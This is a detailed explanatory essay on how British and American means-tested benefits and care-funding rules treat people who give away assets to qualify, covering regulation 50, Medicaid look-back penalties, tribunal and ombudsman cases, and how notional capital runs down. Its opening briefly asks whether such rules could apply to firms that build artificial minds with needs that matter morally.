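# Deliberate deprivation and look-back rules in means-tested benefits, and whether they could apply to makers of needy artificial minds

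## Means tests and the reason people give assets away

Some public support is means-tested, so officials pay only if a claimant's income and savings fall below set limits. Because savings above the limit count against the claimant, someone who is about to need support can gain by giving them to a relative first. British lawyers call this deprivation, which also covers selling an asset for less than it is worth, putting it in a trust and some kinds of spending. Britain and the United States both have rules against it. British officials ask why the person gave up the money. Medicaid is the American public programme that pays for the medical and long-term care of people with low incomes. Its state agencies review the five years before an application and withhold care funding for a period that depends on how much the applicant gave away.

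A similar problem could arise wherever one party decides how much need there will be and another pays to meet it. If it becomes possible to build artificial minds whose needs matter morally, the firm that builds one will choose how large those needs are, and it could keep the profit and leave the public to pay for the upkeep. Judging whether a rule like the ones for benefit claimants would suit such a firm requires knowing how the existing rules work.

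### Three means tests

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on low pay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs it, ignores the first £6,000 of a claimant's savings and refuses claims from anyone with more than £16,000. Between these capital limits, it assumes an income of £4.35 a month for every £250, or part of £250, above £6,000 and deducts that from the award. The government proposed these figures for 2026/27 in *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027* and has since confirmed them in *Benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027* (2025). *Universal credit capital rules*, from the housing charity Shelter, gives the example of a claimant with £8,110, who is £2,110 over the lower limit. That counts as nine slices of £250 after rounding up, so the award falls by £39.15 a month.

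The assumed income comes to about 21% of the money a year, far more than any savings account pays, so in practice claimants have to live off their savings. A single person aged 25 or over with no other income and exactly £16,000 loses £174 of a £424.90 monthly standard allowance and keeps £250.90. With one more pound in savings, they would lose the whole award.

Social care in England has a similar test with different limits. Social care is help with things like washing and dressing, at home or in a care home, and unlike National Health Service treatment it is not free. Councils pay for it, but a person with more than £23,250 gets no help with the bill. Savings under £14,250 do not count. Between the limits, the council assumes that the person can contribute £1 a week for every £250, or part of £250, above the lower limit. Gloucestershire County Council's *Capital, income and tariff income*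 gives the example of Ivy, who has £18,100. She is £3,850 over the lower limit, so she contributes £16 a week. City of York Council lists both limits as current, and Morgan's *The hidden cost of frozen care funding thresholds* reports that the health department has confirmed them for 2026/27. The limits have not changed since 2010, so inflation has pushed some people over limits they would once have been under.

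The King's Fund, a health think tank, estimates that more than 220,000 people in England pay the full cost of their care (Eichler, 2026, *England an outlier on self-funded care, report finds*). About 137,000 of them live in care homes, where they make up a third of residents.

Medicaid has the lowest limit of the three. Burns, Sachar and Watts (2026) surveyed the states in March 2026 for *Medicaid Eligibility Levels for Older Adults and People with Disabilities* and found that most allow a person who needs long-term care $2,000 in assets. Most states borrow the rules of Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. SSI's limit is $2,000 for an individual and $3,000 for a couple, according to *Updated 2026 SSI and Spousal Impoverishment Standards* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. The main exception is California,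 which abolished its asset test in January 2024, ran into a budget deficit, and brought the test back on 1 January 2026 at $130,000. Nursing home residents who pass the asset test must still put nearly all their income toward their care, keeping a personal allowance whose median is $70 a month.

### What the test leaves out

Means tests do not count everything a person owns. Universal Credit officials ignore personal possessions and the value of a personal pension, and can ignore business assets. They also ignore the home for as long as the claimant lives in it, or certain other people do, such as a close relative who has reached pension age. If the claimant has left after a relationship breakdown, or is taking reasonable steps to sell, officials ignore the home for six months, and the DWP can extend that period.

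In English social care the home matters more, because it is often an older person's only large asset. Councils leave it out of the means test while the owner receives care there. They usually count it once the owner moves permanently into a care home, unless a partner or certain other relatives still live in it. The move can therefore put a homeowner far over the limit.

American states generally follow the SSI list of exempt assets, which Stone-Axelrad (2005) sets out in *Medicaid Asset Transfers and Estate Planning*. The list covers the main home, one car, household goods, property essential to earning an income, and small sums for burial and life insurance. For long-term care, most states count the home if the owner's equity exceeds $752,000, though a state may set the limit as high as $1,130,000. A spouse who stays in the community can keep between $32,532 and $162,660 of the couple's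 other assets, depending on the state and the couple. The home's exemption is also partly a postponement, because states must try to recover what they spent on care from the estate after death. They have recovered little. In 2003 they collected $337.2 million, about 0.8% of what Medicaid spent on nursing homes.

Exempting assets such as a home or car also gives applicants a reason to move money into them. Stone-Axelrad pointed out that an applicant $8,000 over the limit could lawfully spend the excess on home improvements or car repairs, since she would be paying a fair price for what she bought.

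### Two neighbours

Suppose two neighbours in Cumbria rent their flats, have £60,000 each in the bank and need a place in a care home. One, the saver, keeps the money. The other, the giver, hands all of it to a son a week before applying to the council. Cumberland Council's *Care charges 2026 to 2027* lists a residential place in an independent home at £836.57 a week. For simplicity, this example ignores the neighbours' pensions, which would make the saver's money last longer.

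The saver pays the full price for about 44 weeks, until the £60,000 has fallen to roughly £23,200. After that, the council pays most of the bill and the saver pays £36 a week or a little less. If both neighbours die after a year, the saver's family inherits about £22,900. With no rule against deprivation, the council would have paid the giver's fees from the first week, and the giver's son would have £60,000. The neighbours had the same savings and illness and received the same care, but the giver's family would end up with £37,100 more, at the taxpayer's expense. Under an American limit of $2,000, a neighbour with $60,000 would have $58,000 at stake.

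Without a deprivation rule, then, a well-advised person would nearly always give assets away. Stone-Axelrad described three ways of getting under the Medicaid limits: being poor already, spending one's money on care until it runs out, or giving it away to qualify sooner. The temptation to give depends a good deal on how the test treats people above the limit. According to Eichler, the King's Fund and its partners found that among comparable countries only the United States, Cyprus and Wales run systems like England's. In the others, everyone who needs care gets some public money, and the means test determines only how much each person adds. Giving assets away can still save a person money under such a system, but it cannot take them from paying the whole cost to paying almost none of it.

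In Britain, officials ask why the giver parted with the £60,000. If getting support was a significant reason, even if not the main one, they treat the giver as still owning it. *Deprivation of capital*, a guide to the Universal Credit rule by the charity Turn2us, lists what the DWP considers, including how much choice the person had and how long before the claim they parted with the money. There is no fixed look-back period, but the date of a gift is evidence of motive, and a gift made the week before a care assessment is very strong evidence that the giver wanted support. The council would then assess the giver as if the £60,000 were still in the bank, though the amount it counts falls over time.

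American states first look at when a gift was made. The agency adds up what the applicant gave away through transfers below market value during the look-back period, then divides the total by the average monthly price of private nursing care. In Stone-Axelrad's example, a gift of $60,000 where care costs $5,000 a month means twelve months without Medicaid payment for that care. Motive still matters, but the applicant has to prove it, and can escape the penalty by showing that the gift was *exclusively* for some other purpose. In Britain, Shelter notes, the DWP must show that getting benefit was a significant purpose. A gift made partly out of love and partly with the nursing-home bill in mind fails both tests. The results differ when nobody can prove the motive, since a British claimant should then keep the benefit and an American applicant should be penalised. They also differ for a gift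 made six years earlier in order to qualify, which is safe in America but in principle still open to challenge in Britain.

### Where the rules came from

British means tests have long depended on why people gave assets away. National assistance replaced the last of the Poor Law in 1948 as the means-tested safety net, followed by supplementary benefit in 1966 and income support in 1988. Under supplementary benefit, officials could treat claimants as still holding resources they had got rid of in order to qualify, and appeal decisions about that rule in the 1980s shaped the test that tribunals now apply to Universal Credit. Councils charged for care homes under the National Assistance Act 1948 until the Care Act 2014 replaced it, with a deprivation rule much like the one for benefits.

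The American rules began in SSI, the cash benefit. The Social Security Administration's staff manual (1996) explains that, from March 1981, a claimant who gave an asset away had its uncompensated value counted for up to 24 months, and losing SSI for that reason could mean losing Medicaid as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid Financial Eligibility for Long-Term Services and Supports* (2015) dates the first legislation to the Tax Equity and Fiscal Responsibility Act of 1982. Both dates can be right if the 1982 Act was the first to deal with transfers in Medicaid itself. In July 1988 Congress removed the penalty from SSI and kept it only in Medicaid.

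The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1993 gave the Medicaid rule most of its present form, with a look-back of 36 months, or 60 for certain trusts, and no upper limit on the length of the penalty. Three years later Congress made it a crime to knowingly give assets away in order to get Medicaid, if a penalty followed. The press and public called this the "Granny Goes to Jail" law, and within about a year Congress replaced it with a ban on advising people, for a fee, to make such gifts, punishable by up to a year in prison. Attorney General Janet Reno told Congress in March 1998 that the ban breached the First Amendment and that her department would not prosecute. A federal court in New York also found it unconstitutional, and nobody has ever enforced it.

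Congress went back to the civil penalty in the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, which President George W. Bush signed on 8 February 2006 (Texas Health and Human Services, 2009). The Act lengthened the look-back for ordinary gifts from three years to five. It also moved the start of the penalty, which had been the date of the gift (*Medicaid and long‐term care*). Under the old start date, a penalty could run out before the giver needed Medicaid.

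### What the rules are for

Supporters give two reasons for these rules. One is fairness to the saver, who paid for a year of care while the neighbour's son kept the money. The other is that people who can afford their own care should pay for it before calling on taxpayers, as critics of Medicaid planning argue in Stone-Axelrad's summary for the senators. CMS's *Transfer of Assets* criticises techniques that "artificially impoverish" applicants. *Supplemental Security Income*, a 1996 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, argued that a transfer restriction would also raise public confidence in SSI.

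The other reason is money, though the published estimates are modest. The same audit estimated the saving from a restriction in SSI at $14.6 million over the six years from 1990 to 1995. The Commonwealth Fund's *Deficit Reduction Act* reports that the 2005 Act's Medicaid provisions together were expected to save $10 billion over ten years. That is about $1 billion a year, compared with the $86.3 billion that Medicaid spent on long-term care in 2003, and the transfer rules account for only part of it. The savings argument, unlike the fairness argument, depends on how many people would otherwise give their assets away.

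Defenders of people who give assets away reply that the asset limits are what is really unfair. *Medicaid Coverage for Long-Term Care* (Stone 2008) reports their view that a $2,000 limit forces people to become virtually destitute before they get help, and that parents should be able to leave something to their children. In England, Simon Bottery of the King's Fund calls what some people pay for their own care "a near 100% inheritance tax in all but name". These are good arguments for higher limits or social insurance, but they do less to justify giving assets away, because only people who hear of the option in time and have a relative they trust with the money can use it.

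One criticism of the rules is that they penalise people who gave money away with no thought of qualifying for benefits. Reif (2017), in *A Penny Saved Can Be a Penalty Earned*, argues that the 2005 Act created a class of sick and poor old people who are refused Medicaid because of gifts they made long before they had reason to expect to need care. In effect, she writes, the law expects them to get the money back and spend it on a nursing home. For example, a woman might give her grandson $15,000 towards a house and have a stroke four years later. If a nursing home costs $5,000 a month, she faces three months without funding. Her grandson has already spent the money, and she has to prove why she gave it to him. States can waive the penalty for undue hardship, if she or someone acting for her knows to ask.

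People with more money can plan around the look-back rule more easily. A couple with several hundred thousand dollars and a lawyer can give away half the money at 70, live on the rest and wait for the five-year look-back period to pass. The woman with the $15,000 could not have planned this way because she did not know she was making a transfer.

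## When giving money away counts as deprivation in British law

In Britain, the woman who gave her grandson $15,000 would probably have kept her support. An English council could treat the gift as deprivation only if it decided that avoiding care charges had been a significant reason for it, which would be hard to argue when she made the gift four years before an unexpected stroke. The regulations contain little to help officials judge why someone parted with money. Most of the detail comes from judges' decisions in benefit appeals since the 1980s and, for social care, from government guidance and decisions on complaints.

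### The wording of regulation 50

Under regulation 50 of *The Universal Credit Regulations 2013*, officials must treat claimants as still having any capital of which they have deprived themselves "for the purpose of securing entitlement" to Universal Credit or to a larger amount of it. The rule covers gifts made during a claim as well as before one.

Bank statements usually settle whether the claimant owned the capital. The capital must also be something that would have reduced the award, since giving away something officials would have ignored doesn't increase anyone's benefit. There can be disputes about what officials should ignore, as in the Upper Tribunal's *SP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2026), where Judge Wikeley considered whether a woman who had rented out a property was taking steps to get it back. Taking such steps can keep a property out of the means test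 for a time.

Deprivation of capital covers more than gifts. Case 1586/97, on the benefits advisers' website rightsnet, concerned a man who had sold his house to his daughter. She had probably never paid about £5,000 of the stated price. The Social Security Commissioner, one of the judges who heard second-level benefit appeals until the Upper Tribunal took over in 2008, said that deprivation is an ordinary English word, and that knowingly selling for too little or letting a debtor off a debt could amount to it.

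Claimants have to show where the money went. The DWP's staff guidance suggests documents that transfer ownership, deeds of gift or trust, and receipts. If claimants cannot show that the money has gone, officials can conclude that they still have it and do not need to consider why they might have given it away.

### Debts and reasonable purchases

Under regulation 50, claimants do not deprive themselves of capital by using it to reduce or pay a debt they owe, or to buy goods or services if the spending was reasonable in their circumstances.

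The Upper Tribunal's *Decision Summary Information* records how a Commissioner treated debt repayments under the older benefits in *R(SB) 12/91*, a reported 1991 decision on supplementary benefit. If a debt is due now and the lender could enforce it in court, the borrower has no choice about paying, so the payment cannot be a way of getting benefit. The Commissioner contrasted this with paying early, giving the example of an ordinary mortgage, where the borrower need only keep up the instalments. Anyone who pays off more than that has chosen to, so the tribunal has to ask whether they did it to get benefit.

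The Universal Credit exception is more generous, because it covers any debt the claimant owes, whether or not it is due. On its wording, a woman with £20,000 in savings could pay £8,000 off her mortgage the week before claiming and still get the benefit, even if she did it to qualify. This costs the taxpayer money, but it is easier to defend than a gift to a relative, because the payment makes neither her nor her family richer.

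The exception for purchases also changed the law. An adviser in a 2006 rightsnet discussion quoted a decision in which a Commissioner compared two people spending their savings. One replaced a car that had just failed its MOT, the annual roadworthiness test, and could use the car's condition as evidence that getting benefit was not the aim. The other repeatedly bought the same luxury items and had no such evidence. The Commissioner added that reasonableness did not decide either case, because it was only one of the circumstances a tribunal should weigh. Under regulation 50, showing that a purchase was reasonable is enough for the claimant to win. If the purchase was unreasonable, officials must still show that the claimant's aim was to get benefit.

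### What the claimant knew and wanted

A tribunal must find, as a fact, that a claimant knew a capital limit existed before it can decide that they gave money away to get under it. Garden Court Chambers' *The Deprivation of Capital Rule in Welfare Benefits* (2012), a summary of the case law by a set of London barristers, cites R(SB) 2/91 for this rule. How much more the claimant must have known depends on the case. In CH/264/2006, the Commissioner said that a tribunal could not infer that a claimant acted for the purpose of getting benefit if they did not know that the amount of capital could affect it. The Commissioner also said that knowledge is not always enough, because people can know a rule without acting on it.

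Another Commissioner, J. G. Monroe, seems to have been the first to use the phrase "significant operative purpose", in R(SB) 40/85. The Social Security Commissioner's *R(H) 1/06* (2005), a housing benefit decision, repeats his example. A man has £1,000 too much to claim supplementary benefit, and his income falls short of his needs by about £1,000 a year. The money would cover that shortfall for twelve months. Instead he spends it on carpeting the whole house and claims straight away, so he has the same amount to live on and new carpets as well. Monroe thought a tribunal could properly find deprivation, even though the man also wanted the carpets. Getting benefit does not have to be the only aim or the main one, but it has to be more than incidental.

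This man might do better under Universal Credit, because carpets are goods and he could argue that buying them was reasonable. A tribunal might reply that spending a year's living money on carpets is not reasonable. Monroe did not have to decide this, because he was asking only about the man's purpose.

The 2005 decision was about a man with schizophrenia who lived alone in a housing association flat in Knaresborough. Late in 2001 he received about £42,000 from his aunt's estate, and on 2 January 2002 he rang the council to say he was over the limit and no longer wished to claim housing benefit. He then repaid debts, drank compulsively, took foreign holidays, bought things for his home and tried to set up a business. In May he claimed again. The council paid him £1,820.50 over five months, then looked into what had happened to the inheritance. It decided that he had deprived himself of £68,845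 to claim benefit, and asked him to repay what it had paid him.

He appealed and lost. The tribunal accepted that he was ill, but found that he could manage his own affairs and knew he was spending imprudently. It concluded that a significant purpose of the spending was to get housing benefit. Commissioner Howell set the decision aside because the question was what this particular man had intended, and showing that he had been rash did not answer it. A psychiatric nurse had also given evidence that he was unlikely to have fully appreciated what his behaviour might lead to.

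Howell also went through the man's account statements, which neither the council nor the tribunal had done properly. Between the phone call and the new claim, the man had spent a little over £23,000, about a third of what the council alleged. Part of that went on bank debts that were already with collection agencies. The last £30,945 of the inheritance did not reach him until January 2003, months after that claim. Howell sent the case to a new tribunal to decide how much of the spending went beyond a reasonable level, and then whether the man had spent that excess in order to get back on benefit.

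Claimants who come into money do not have to live as frugally as they did on benefit. A panel of Commissioners held in R(IS) 1/91 that tribunals should allow for reasonable and modest living costs, though not gambling. According to Garden Court Chambers, a Commissioner later ruled that a tribunal was wrong to expect a claimant to spend a whole inheritance on the living costs that benefits used to cover.

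### Foreseeing a result and intending it

Someone who spends most of an inheritance can usually foresee claiming benefit again, but in CH/1873/2005 the Commissioner held that foreseeing this does not by itself show that they intended it. The Upper Tribunal went further in *SH v Tower Hamlets* (2011), saying that getting benefit must have been a positive part of the claimant's planning. Claimants may have misjudged what they were doing, or may have known about housing benefit but not thought about it, in which case they cannot have acted in order to get it.

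In an older case, CIS/236/1991, a man had lost his savings speculating on the stock market. According to a summary in *Decision needed* (2005), a discussion among advisers, officials had not proved that he did so to obtain income support. Speculation would be an unreliable way to qualify, since he might have made a profit.

In a harder case, described by an adviser on rightsnet, a client with post-traumatic stress disorder after years of childhood abuse inherited £100,000 and a house from one of the people involved in the abuse. She wanted nothing to do with either, and gave the cash to charity. The council stopped her housing benefit. She may well have foreseen that she would go on needing benefit, but she had an obvious reason for not keeping the money. If that was why she gave it away, the case law supports her. If she still owns the house, though, officials can count it without proving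 anything about her intentions.

Tribunals do find against people on circumstantial evidence. The High Court's *Hook, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2007) describes an example. Stephen Hook was severely disabled and lived on benefits. In December 2003 the benefit office told him by phone that his benefits would be affected if his new partner moved in, since she had about £150,000 from the sale of her former home. She moved in about fifteen months later. By then the money had gone. Some went on debts and living costs, but £30,000 went on her daughter's student loan and £17,500 on a Caribbean holiday for members of the family. The tribunal decided that she had parted with this £47,500 knowing that the couple would be able to claim once she joined him.

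Officials count a couple's capital together, so Hook lost his income support, housing benefit and council tax benefit because of money his partner had spent before they lived together. He went to the High Court, where nobody disputed the tribunal's findings of fact and the argument was mainly about his right to a home and family life. The judge thought the tribunal had been entitled to apply the rule to spending before the couple moved in together, because the rule would otherwise be easy to evade.

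### The social care version

Councils apply a similar test to care charges, but they also have to consider what the person expected when they made the gift. Someone who gives away a house may not need care for years, if ever, while a benefit claimant usually gives money away shortly before or during a claim.

The government sets out the test in Annex E of its statutory guidance, which councils must take into account. Councils consider whether the person could reasonably have expected, when parting with the asset, to need care and support and to have to contribute to its cost. They also consider whether avoiding the charge was a significant motivation in the timing of the disposal. In one example, Mrs Kapoor has £18,000 and spends £10,500 of it on a car. Two weeks later she moves into a care home and gives the car to her daughter. The council should consider deprivation if she knew about the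 move when she bought the car, but not if she moved in an emergency that she had no reason to expect.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about councils in England, explained how it reads Annex E in its guidance for practitioners (2022). People do not need to know the exact capital limit, as a court held in *Yule v South Lanarkshire Council* (2000), but they must have known that they might have to contribute. Someone who already has care needs and knows that councils charge for care has not necessarily given money away to avoid the charge, so the council still has to consider the motive and explain its conclusion.

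The care rules also favour the person receiving care because a council can choose whether to treat someone who meets the test as still having the money, whereas the DWP must do so. On debts, Annex E matches the Universal Credit rule, so paying one off is not deprivation even if it was not yet due. The government has revised the guidance several times. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Care Act 2014* (2016) lists changes from July 2025 and October 2026 about compensation payments, payments for children, changes in the National Health Service, broken links and grammar. None of those entries mentions the deprivation test.

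### A wedding, a family loan and an old gift of a house

Suppose a man with £20,000 in savings loses his job, pays £9,000 for his daughter's wedding and claims Universal Credit with the remaining £11,000. If he pays the venue and the caterer himself, he is buying services, which does not count as deprivation if £9,000 was reasonable in his circumstances. If he gives the couple the money, that exception does not apply, and the DWP has to ask why he gave it. A date and budget agreed before he lost his job would be good evidence that he only meant to pay for the wedding. An extra £5,000 for the honeymoon, added the week after he lost his job, would be harder to explain.

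If the father needs care instead of Universal Credit, the council should consider similar factors. The Ombudsman tells councils to look at how large a gift was compared with the person's savings, what it was for, and whether the person had always been generous. In one complaint, Mrs Z had paid for her own care home for more than seven years and given her family £74,250 over that time. The council called this deprivation because the gifts had grown after she moved into the home. The Ombudsman found that the council had overlooked several facts, including that she had spent 70% of her money on care fees and had little to give until she sold her house.

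Repaying a family loan early used to be more likely to count as deprivation. Suppose a woman borrows £12,000 from her daughter for a new roof, to pay back over ten years, then inherits £25,000, repays everything at once and claims benefit. In the 1991 decision the claimant also said that he owed money to his daughters, and the Commissioner told the tribunal to check that the debt was real, legally enforceable and due immediately. This woman's debt was not due immediately, so the tribunal would have had to decide why she repaid it early. Under Universal Credit, it should be enough that she owed the money. Officials are then more likely to question whether the loan existed than why she repaid it. Families often put nothing in writing, and the Commissioner thought that tribunals should treat "bland, unsupported allegations" of debt with grave suspicion. A bank statement showing £12,000 arriving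 from the daughter would help her more than any explanation of her motives.

There is no time limit on how far back a council can look for deliberate deprivation. The Ombudsman says people often believe that a gift is safe after seven years, which is a rule about inheritance tax. But the council needs evidence that the person knew, at the time of the gift, that they would need care and have to pay for it, and such evidence gets weaker the further back the gift was made. A healthy 72-year-old who signs her house over to her son and develops dementia at 82 should be safe, unless something else shows that she expected to need care.

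Local Government Lawyer's *Council wrongly decided man deprived himself of assets* describes a case involving Sheffield City Council. A widower of 86 put his home in a family trust in December 2016 and moved permanently into a care home in May 2024. His son said the trust was meant to divide the house equally between four children. The council had some evidence that the father knew about care charges, because social services had written about payment when his wife was receiving care. It had much weaker evidence that he expected to need care himself, relying on his high blood pressure, which he was treating with medication. The Ombudsman pointed out that if the treatment was working, he was not necessarily more likely to need care than anyone else. It also criticised the council for citing medical records from after 2016, and recommended that a panel reconsider the case.

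I think the Ombudsman was right about the blood pressure. Many people in their eighties will need care, and most have some health condition. If that were enough to show that they expected to need care, a council could challenge almost any large gift by an old person who had heard of care charges.

### Two complaints

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman looks at how a council reached its decision, and cannot question the outcome if the council went about it properly. It upheld the complaint in *Norfolk County Council (24 013 283)* (2025). In October 2022 a man the decision calls Mr Y gave £34,000 to each of his two children, which left him with about £10,000. He came out of hospital in June 2023 needing care at home, and moved into a care home that December. The council counted the £68,000 as if he still had it and charged him the full cost.

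At first the council said only that Mr Y had been "known to social services" when he made the gifts. Later it relied heavily on a doctor's referral from early October 2022, which mentioned that he was paying a private carer. His son told the council that there had never been a carer, only a cleaner. The council still cited the carer when it rejected his appeal, and admitted the mistake only after he complained. It had itself decided twice in 2022 that Mr Y did not need care. It never found out exactly when he made the gifts, so it did not know whether they came before or after the referral. The son said that his share had gone on debts from the pandemic, and the council did not properly record why this failed to persuade it. It never asked why the other child had received £34,000.

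The son and his wife filled in the assessment form while Mr Y was in hospital. They answered "No" when it asked whether he had given money away, although Mr Y had already told a social worker about the gifts. The Ombudsman did not decide whether the gifts were deprivation. The council agreed to apologise, pay the family for their distress and reconsider the case.

The Ombudsman's guidance describes a complaint that the Ombudsman did not uphold. Mrs Y moved from her house into sheltered accommodation. A year later her family sold the house and shared out the money, saying she had told them to. About eighteen months after that, she went into a nursing home. The council recorded that she had been losing her memory and growing frail, and that doctors had diagnosed dementia shortly before the sale. It also noted that her partner had lived in residential care that he had to pay for and that the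 family had managed the costs, so they all knew about the charges. On motive, it reasoned that she could have left the money to her family in her will instead.

The Ombudsman found no fault. The diagnosis and the partner's fees are strong evidence that Mrs Y expected to need care and to pay for it. The point about the will seems weaker to me, because it applies to almost any gift a parent makes. She might have wanted her children to have the money while they needed it. Still, the council had asked the right questions and written down its answers, which Norfolk had not done.

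### Can anyone prove a motive?

One objection to the British approach is that it depends on a person's purpose, which nobody else can observe directly. People who give money away to get benefits rarely record that reason, and those who plan most carefully will have another explanation ready. Two people could also make the same gift and be treated differently because their reasons differed.

Commissioner Howell said that tribunals routinely decide what a claimant's purpose was. Direct evidence of purpose is unlikely, so they infer it from what the claimant knew about the rules, the nature and timing of the disposals, and when and how the claim was made. They need only decide what is more likely than not. In a case that reached the Upper Tribunal, a woman on income support had withdrawn money on the day an officer visited her, and said this was a coincidence. The first tribunal disbelieved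 her without needing direct evidence of what she was thinking, but the Upper Tribunal then had to consider whether the money had gone on a debt she had to pay.

I find this answer convincing for large gifts made shortly before a claim. The worst mistakes in these cases were about facts rather than motive, and checking the records could have caught them. The Knaresborough tribunal relied on the wrong amount of money, and Norfolk relied on a carer who did not exist. The answer is less convincing for old gifts within families, where love, tax, fairness between children and fear of care fees may all have played a part, and the person may no longer be able to say which mattered. A council can then do little more than guess. Since it has to show that avoiding charges was a significant motive, it should find for the family when it cannot tell.

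The test can also disadvantage honest people, because someone who never asks about the rules leaves less evidence. The man in Knaresborough rang the council to report his inheritance, and the tribunal used that call as proof that he knew about the limit. Hook's call to the benefit office put on record that the limit had come up long before his partner moved in. Officials could avoid this by ignoring motive and looking only at dates, as Medicaid agencies do initially, but they would then penalise the grandmother again.

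When the Ombudsman issued its guidance, David Fothergill of the Local Government Association, which represents councils, told Local Government Lawyer that people who try to avoid paying for their care put more pressure on the system and are unfair to those who contribute. He also supported clearer guidance. The Ombudsman investigates only about 40 deprivation complaints in detail each year, nearly all made by people a council disbelieved or by their families. Nobody complains when a council accepts a false story, so the published decisions cannot show how often that happens.

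## Notional capital: how the money is counted, how it shrinks and who can be made to pay

When officials decide that someone gave money away to get support, they add that money to the person's remaining savings. The added money is usually called notional capital. *ADM Chapter H1*, the DWP's guide for its decision makers, refers to treating people "as having capital they do not have". In both Universal Credit and social care, notional capital shrinks over time, because otherwise one gift could bar a person from support for life. Advisers call this the diminishing notional capital rule.

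In *UC and Notional Capital*, a discussion on rightsnet, one adviser explained why officials should reduce notional capital every month. It represents money that claimants could have used for their living costs, and if they had kept it, they would have spent some of it each month.

### Two speeds in Universal Credit

Officials recalculate the notional capital for each monthly assessment period, under regulation 50(3) of *The Universal Credit Regulations 2013*. While it is above £16,000, they pay nothing and subtract from it the award the claimant would otherwise have received. Once it is between £6,000 and £16,000, they pay the award minus the assumed income from capital, and subtract that assumed income from the notional capital.

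Suppose a woman gave her brother £25,000 in order to qualify. She has no other savings and would get £1,000 a month if not for the gift. She gets nothing in the first month, and officials reduce the £25,000 to £24,000 for the second. After nine months without benefit, the figure is £16,000. She now qualifies, because the DWP's guidance *Treatment of capital* allows claims from people with capital "up to and including" the limit. She is £10,000 over the lower limit of £6,000, so the DWP withholds £4.35 for every £250 of the excess, or £174, and pays her £826. The next month's figure is £16,000 − £174 = £15,826.

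The table carries this forward, assuming that her award and the limits never change.

| Month of claim | Notional capital at the start | Amount withheld | Universal Credit paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £25,000.00 | £1,000.00 | nothing |
| 9 | £17,000.00 | £1,000.00 | nothing |
| 10 | £16,000.00 | £174.00 | £826.00 |
| 49 | £10,975.75 | £87.00 | £913.00 |
| 77 | £8,996.50 | £52.20 | £947.80 |
| 135 | £6,999.85 | £17.40 | £982.60 |
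| 197 | £6,247.30 | £4.35 | £995.65 |
| 254 | £5,999.35 | nothing | £1,000.00 |

The first £9,000 takes nine months to run down, and the next £10,000 takes twenty years and four months. The DWP withholds £19,000, which is all she gave away except the £6,000 that officials would have ignored if she had kept it.

The second stage is slow because the deduction shrinks along with the capital. Each month officials deduct £4.35 for every £250 above £6,000, or about 1.74% of the excess, so the excess halves roughly every three and a quarter years. It reaches zero only because officials count part of a £250 slice as a whole one, and even then the last £250 takes 57 months to go. The later deductions are small, at £26.10 a month ten years after she claims.

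Most of the hardship comes in the first nine months, and how long that stage lasts depends on the size of the award. A single person aged 25 or over entitled only to the £424.90 standard allowance would wait 22 months, because officials subtract less each month. A family with children and a high rent would get through the same £9,000 much faster than in either of these cases, but would go without a larger payment while they waited.

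The calculation treats the woman like a saver who spends exactly what the DWP withholds, but a real saver can spend more. If a saver's boiler breaks, she can buy a new one, and her capital falls by the price. The woman who gave her money away has to pay for a new boiler some other way, and the purchase doesn't reduce her notional capital.

Claimants who also have real savings can do worse still. Officials add real and notional capital together when they decide whether someone is over £16,000, but under regulation 50(3) the rate at which notional capital falls depends only on the notional amount. Suppose a man has £12,000 of notional capital and £5,000 in the bank, and would otherwise get £1,000 a month. His total is £17,000, so he gets nothing, yet on the wording of the regulation his notional capital falls by only £104.40 for the month. He will soon be under the limit, because he has to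 live on the £5,000. But notional capital of £6,000 or less does not fall at all, so it would keep counting against him if he later built up savings.

### Fifteen months at the same rate

The rightsnet discussion began with the case of a man who had no money. He had spent his savings on his daughter's wedding, and a tribunal had refused to accept this as a good reason. The DWP treated him as having more than £13,000 and withheld £126.15 a month, an amount that had not changed fifteen months later.

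Advisers worked backwards from the deduction, which was 29 slices of £4.35 and so implied notional capital of up to £13,250. Two months of deductions should have reduced that capital to £12,997.70, making the third deduction £121.80. On the same basis, the fifteenth should have been £100.05. Over the fifteen months the DWP withheld £1,892.25, when on these figures it should have withheld £1,705.20.

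The overcharge of £187 is small compared with the original finding, but it would have grown every month. One adviser suspected that the DWP had recorded the money as real savings, whose recorded value does not fall until the claimant reports a drop. The payment statement attributed the deduction to "savings, investments or capital over £6000", so a claimant who had never heard of the diminishing rule would have had no reason to ask why the figure had stayed the same.

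Councils make similar mistakes. The law firm Nelsons, in *Local Government & Social Care Ombudsman Publishes On Care Finance Decisions*, lists failure to calculate notional capital correctly among the common faults the Ombudsman has found.

### Care charges

For social care in England, councils follow *The Care and Support (Charging and Assessment of Resources) Regulations 2014*. Under regulation 22, a person who gave money away to reduce their charges "is to be treated as possessing" it, which is the same mandatory wording as in the benefit rule. Councils' discretion comes afterwards, when they decide whom to bill and whether to pursue the debt.

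The reduction in regulation 23 is simpler than the one for Universal Credit. Each week the council reduces the notional capital by the difference between the charge it has set and the charge it would have set without the notional capital. Unlike the benefit rule, this gives people with savings of their own full credit for what the gift costs them.

Suppose a man gave away £50,000 before moving permanently into a care home, and the gift raises his charge by £750 a week. His notional capital falls by that £750 each week, so after 36 weeks it is £23,000, just below the upper limit of £23,250. The council then starts to help with the fees, but adds £35 a week to his own contribution, which is £1 for each £250 of notional capital above the lower limit of £14,250. From then on the notional capital falls by £35 a week, then £34, and so on as the added contribution shrinks. It would take another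 1,035 weeks, almost twenty years, to reach £14,250, which is far longer than most people live in a care home.

Someone who needs less care stays above the limit for longer. If the man had stayed at home and the gift had added only £150 a week to his charges, the £50,000 would have taken 179 weeks, or nearly three and a half years, to fall below £23,250.

On paper, the rule treats the two neighbours in Cumbria as its designers intended. The giver's notional £60,000 falls by £836.57 a week and drops below the limit after 44 weeks, just as the saver's real money does. But the saver can pay the bills, while the giver owes the council about £36,800 because his son has the money.

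### Injury compensation in a trust

Regulation 22 exempts personal injury compensation from the ban on sheltering savings in a trust if the money goes into a trust for the injured person. A separate rule requires councils to ignore the value of that trust. Under these two rules, a person with millions of pounds for their care can qualify for care at the council's expense.

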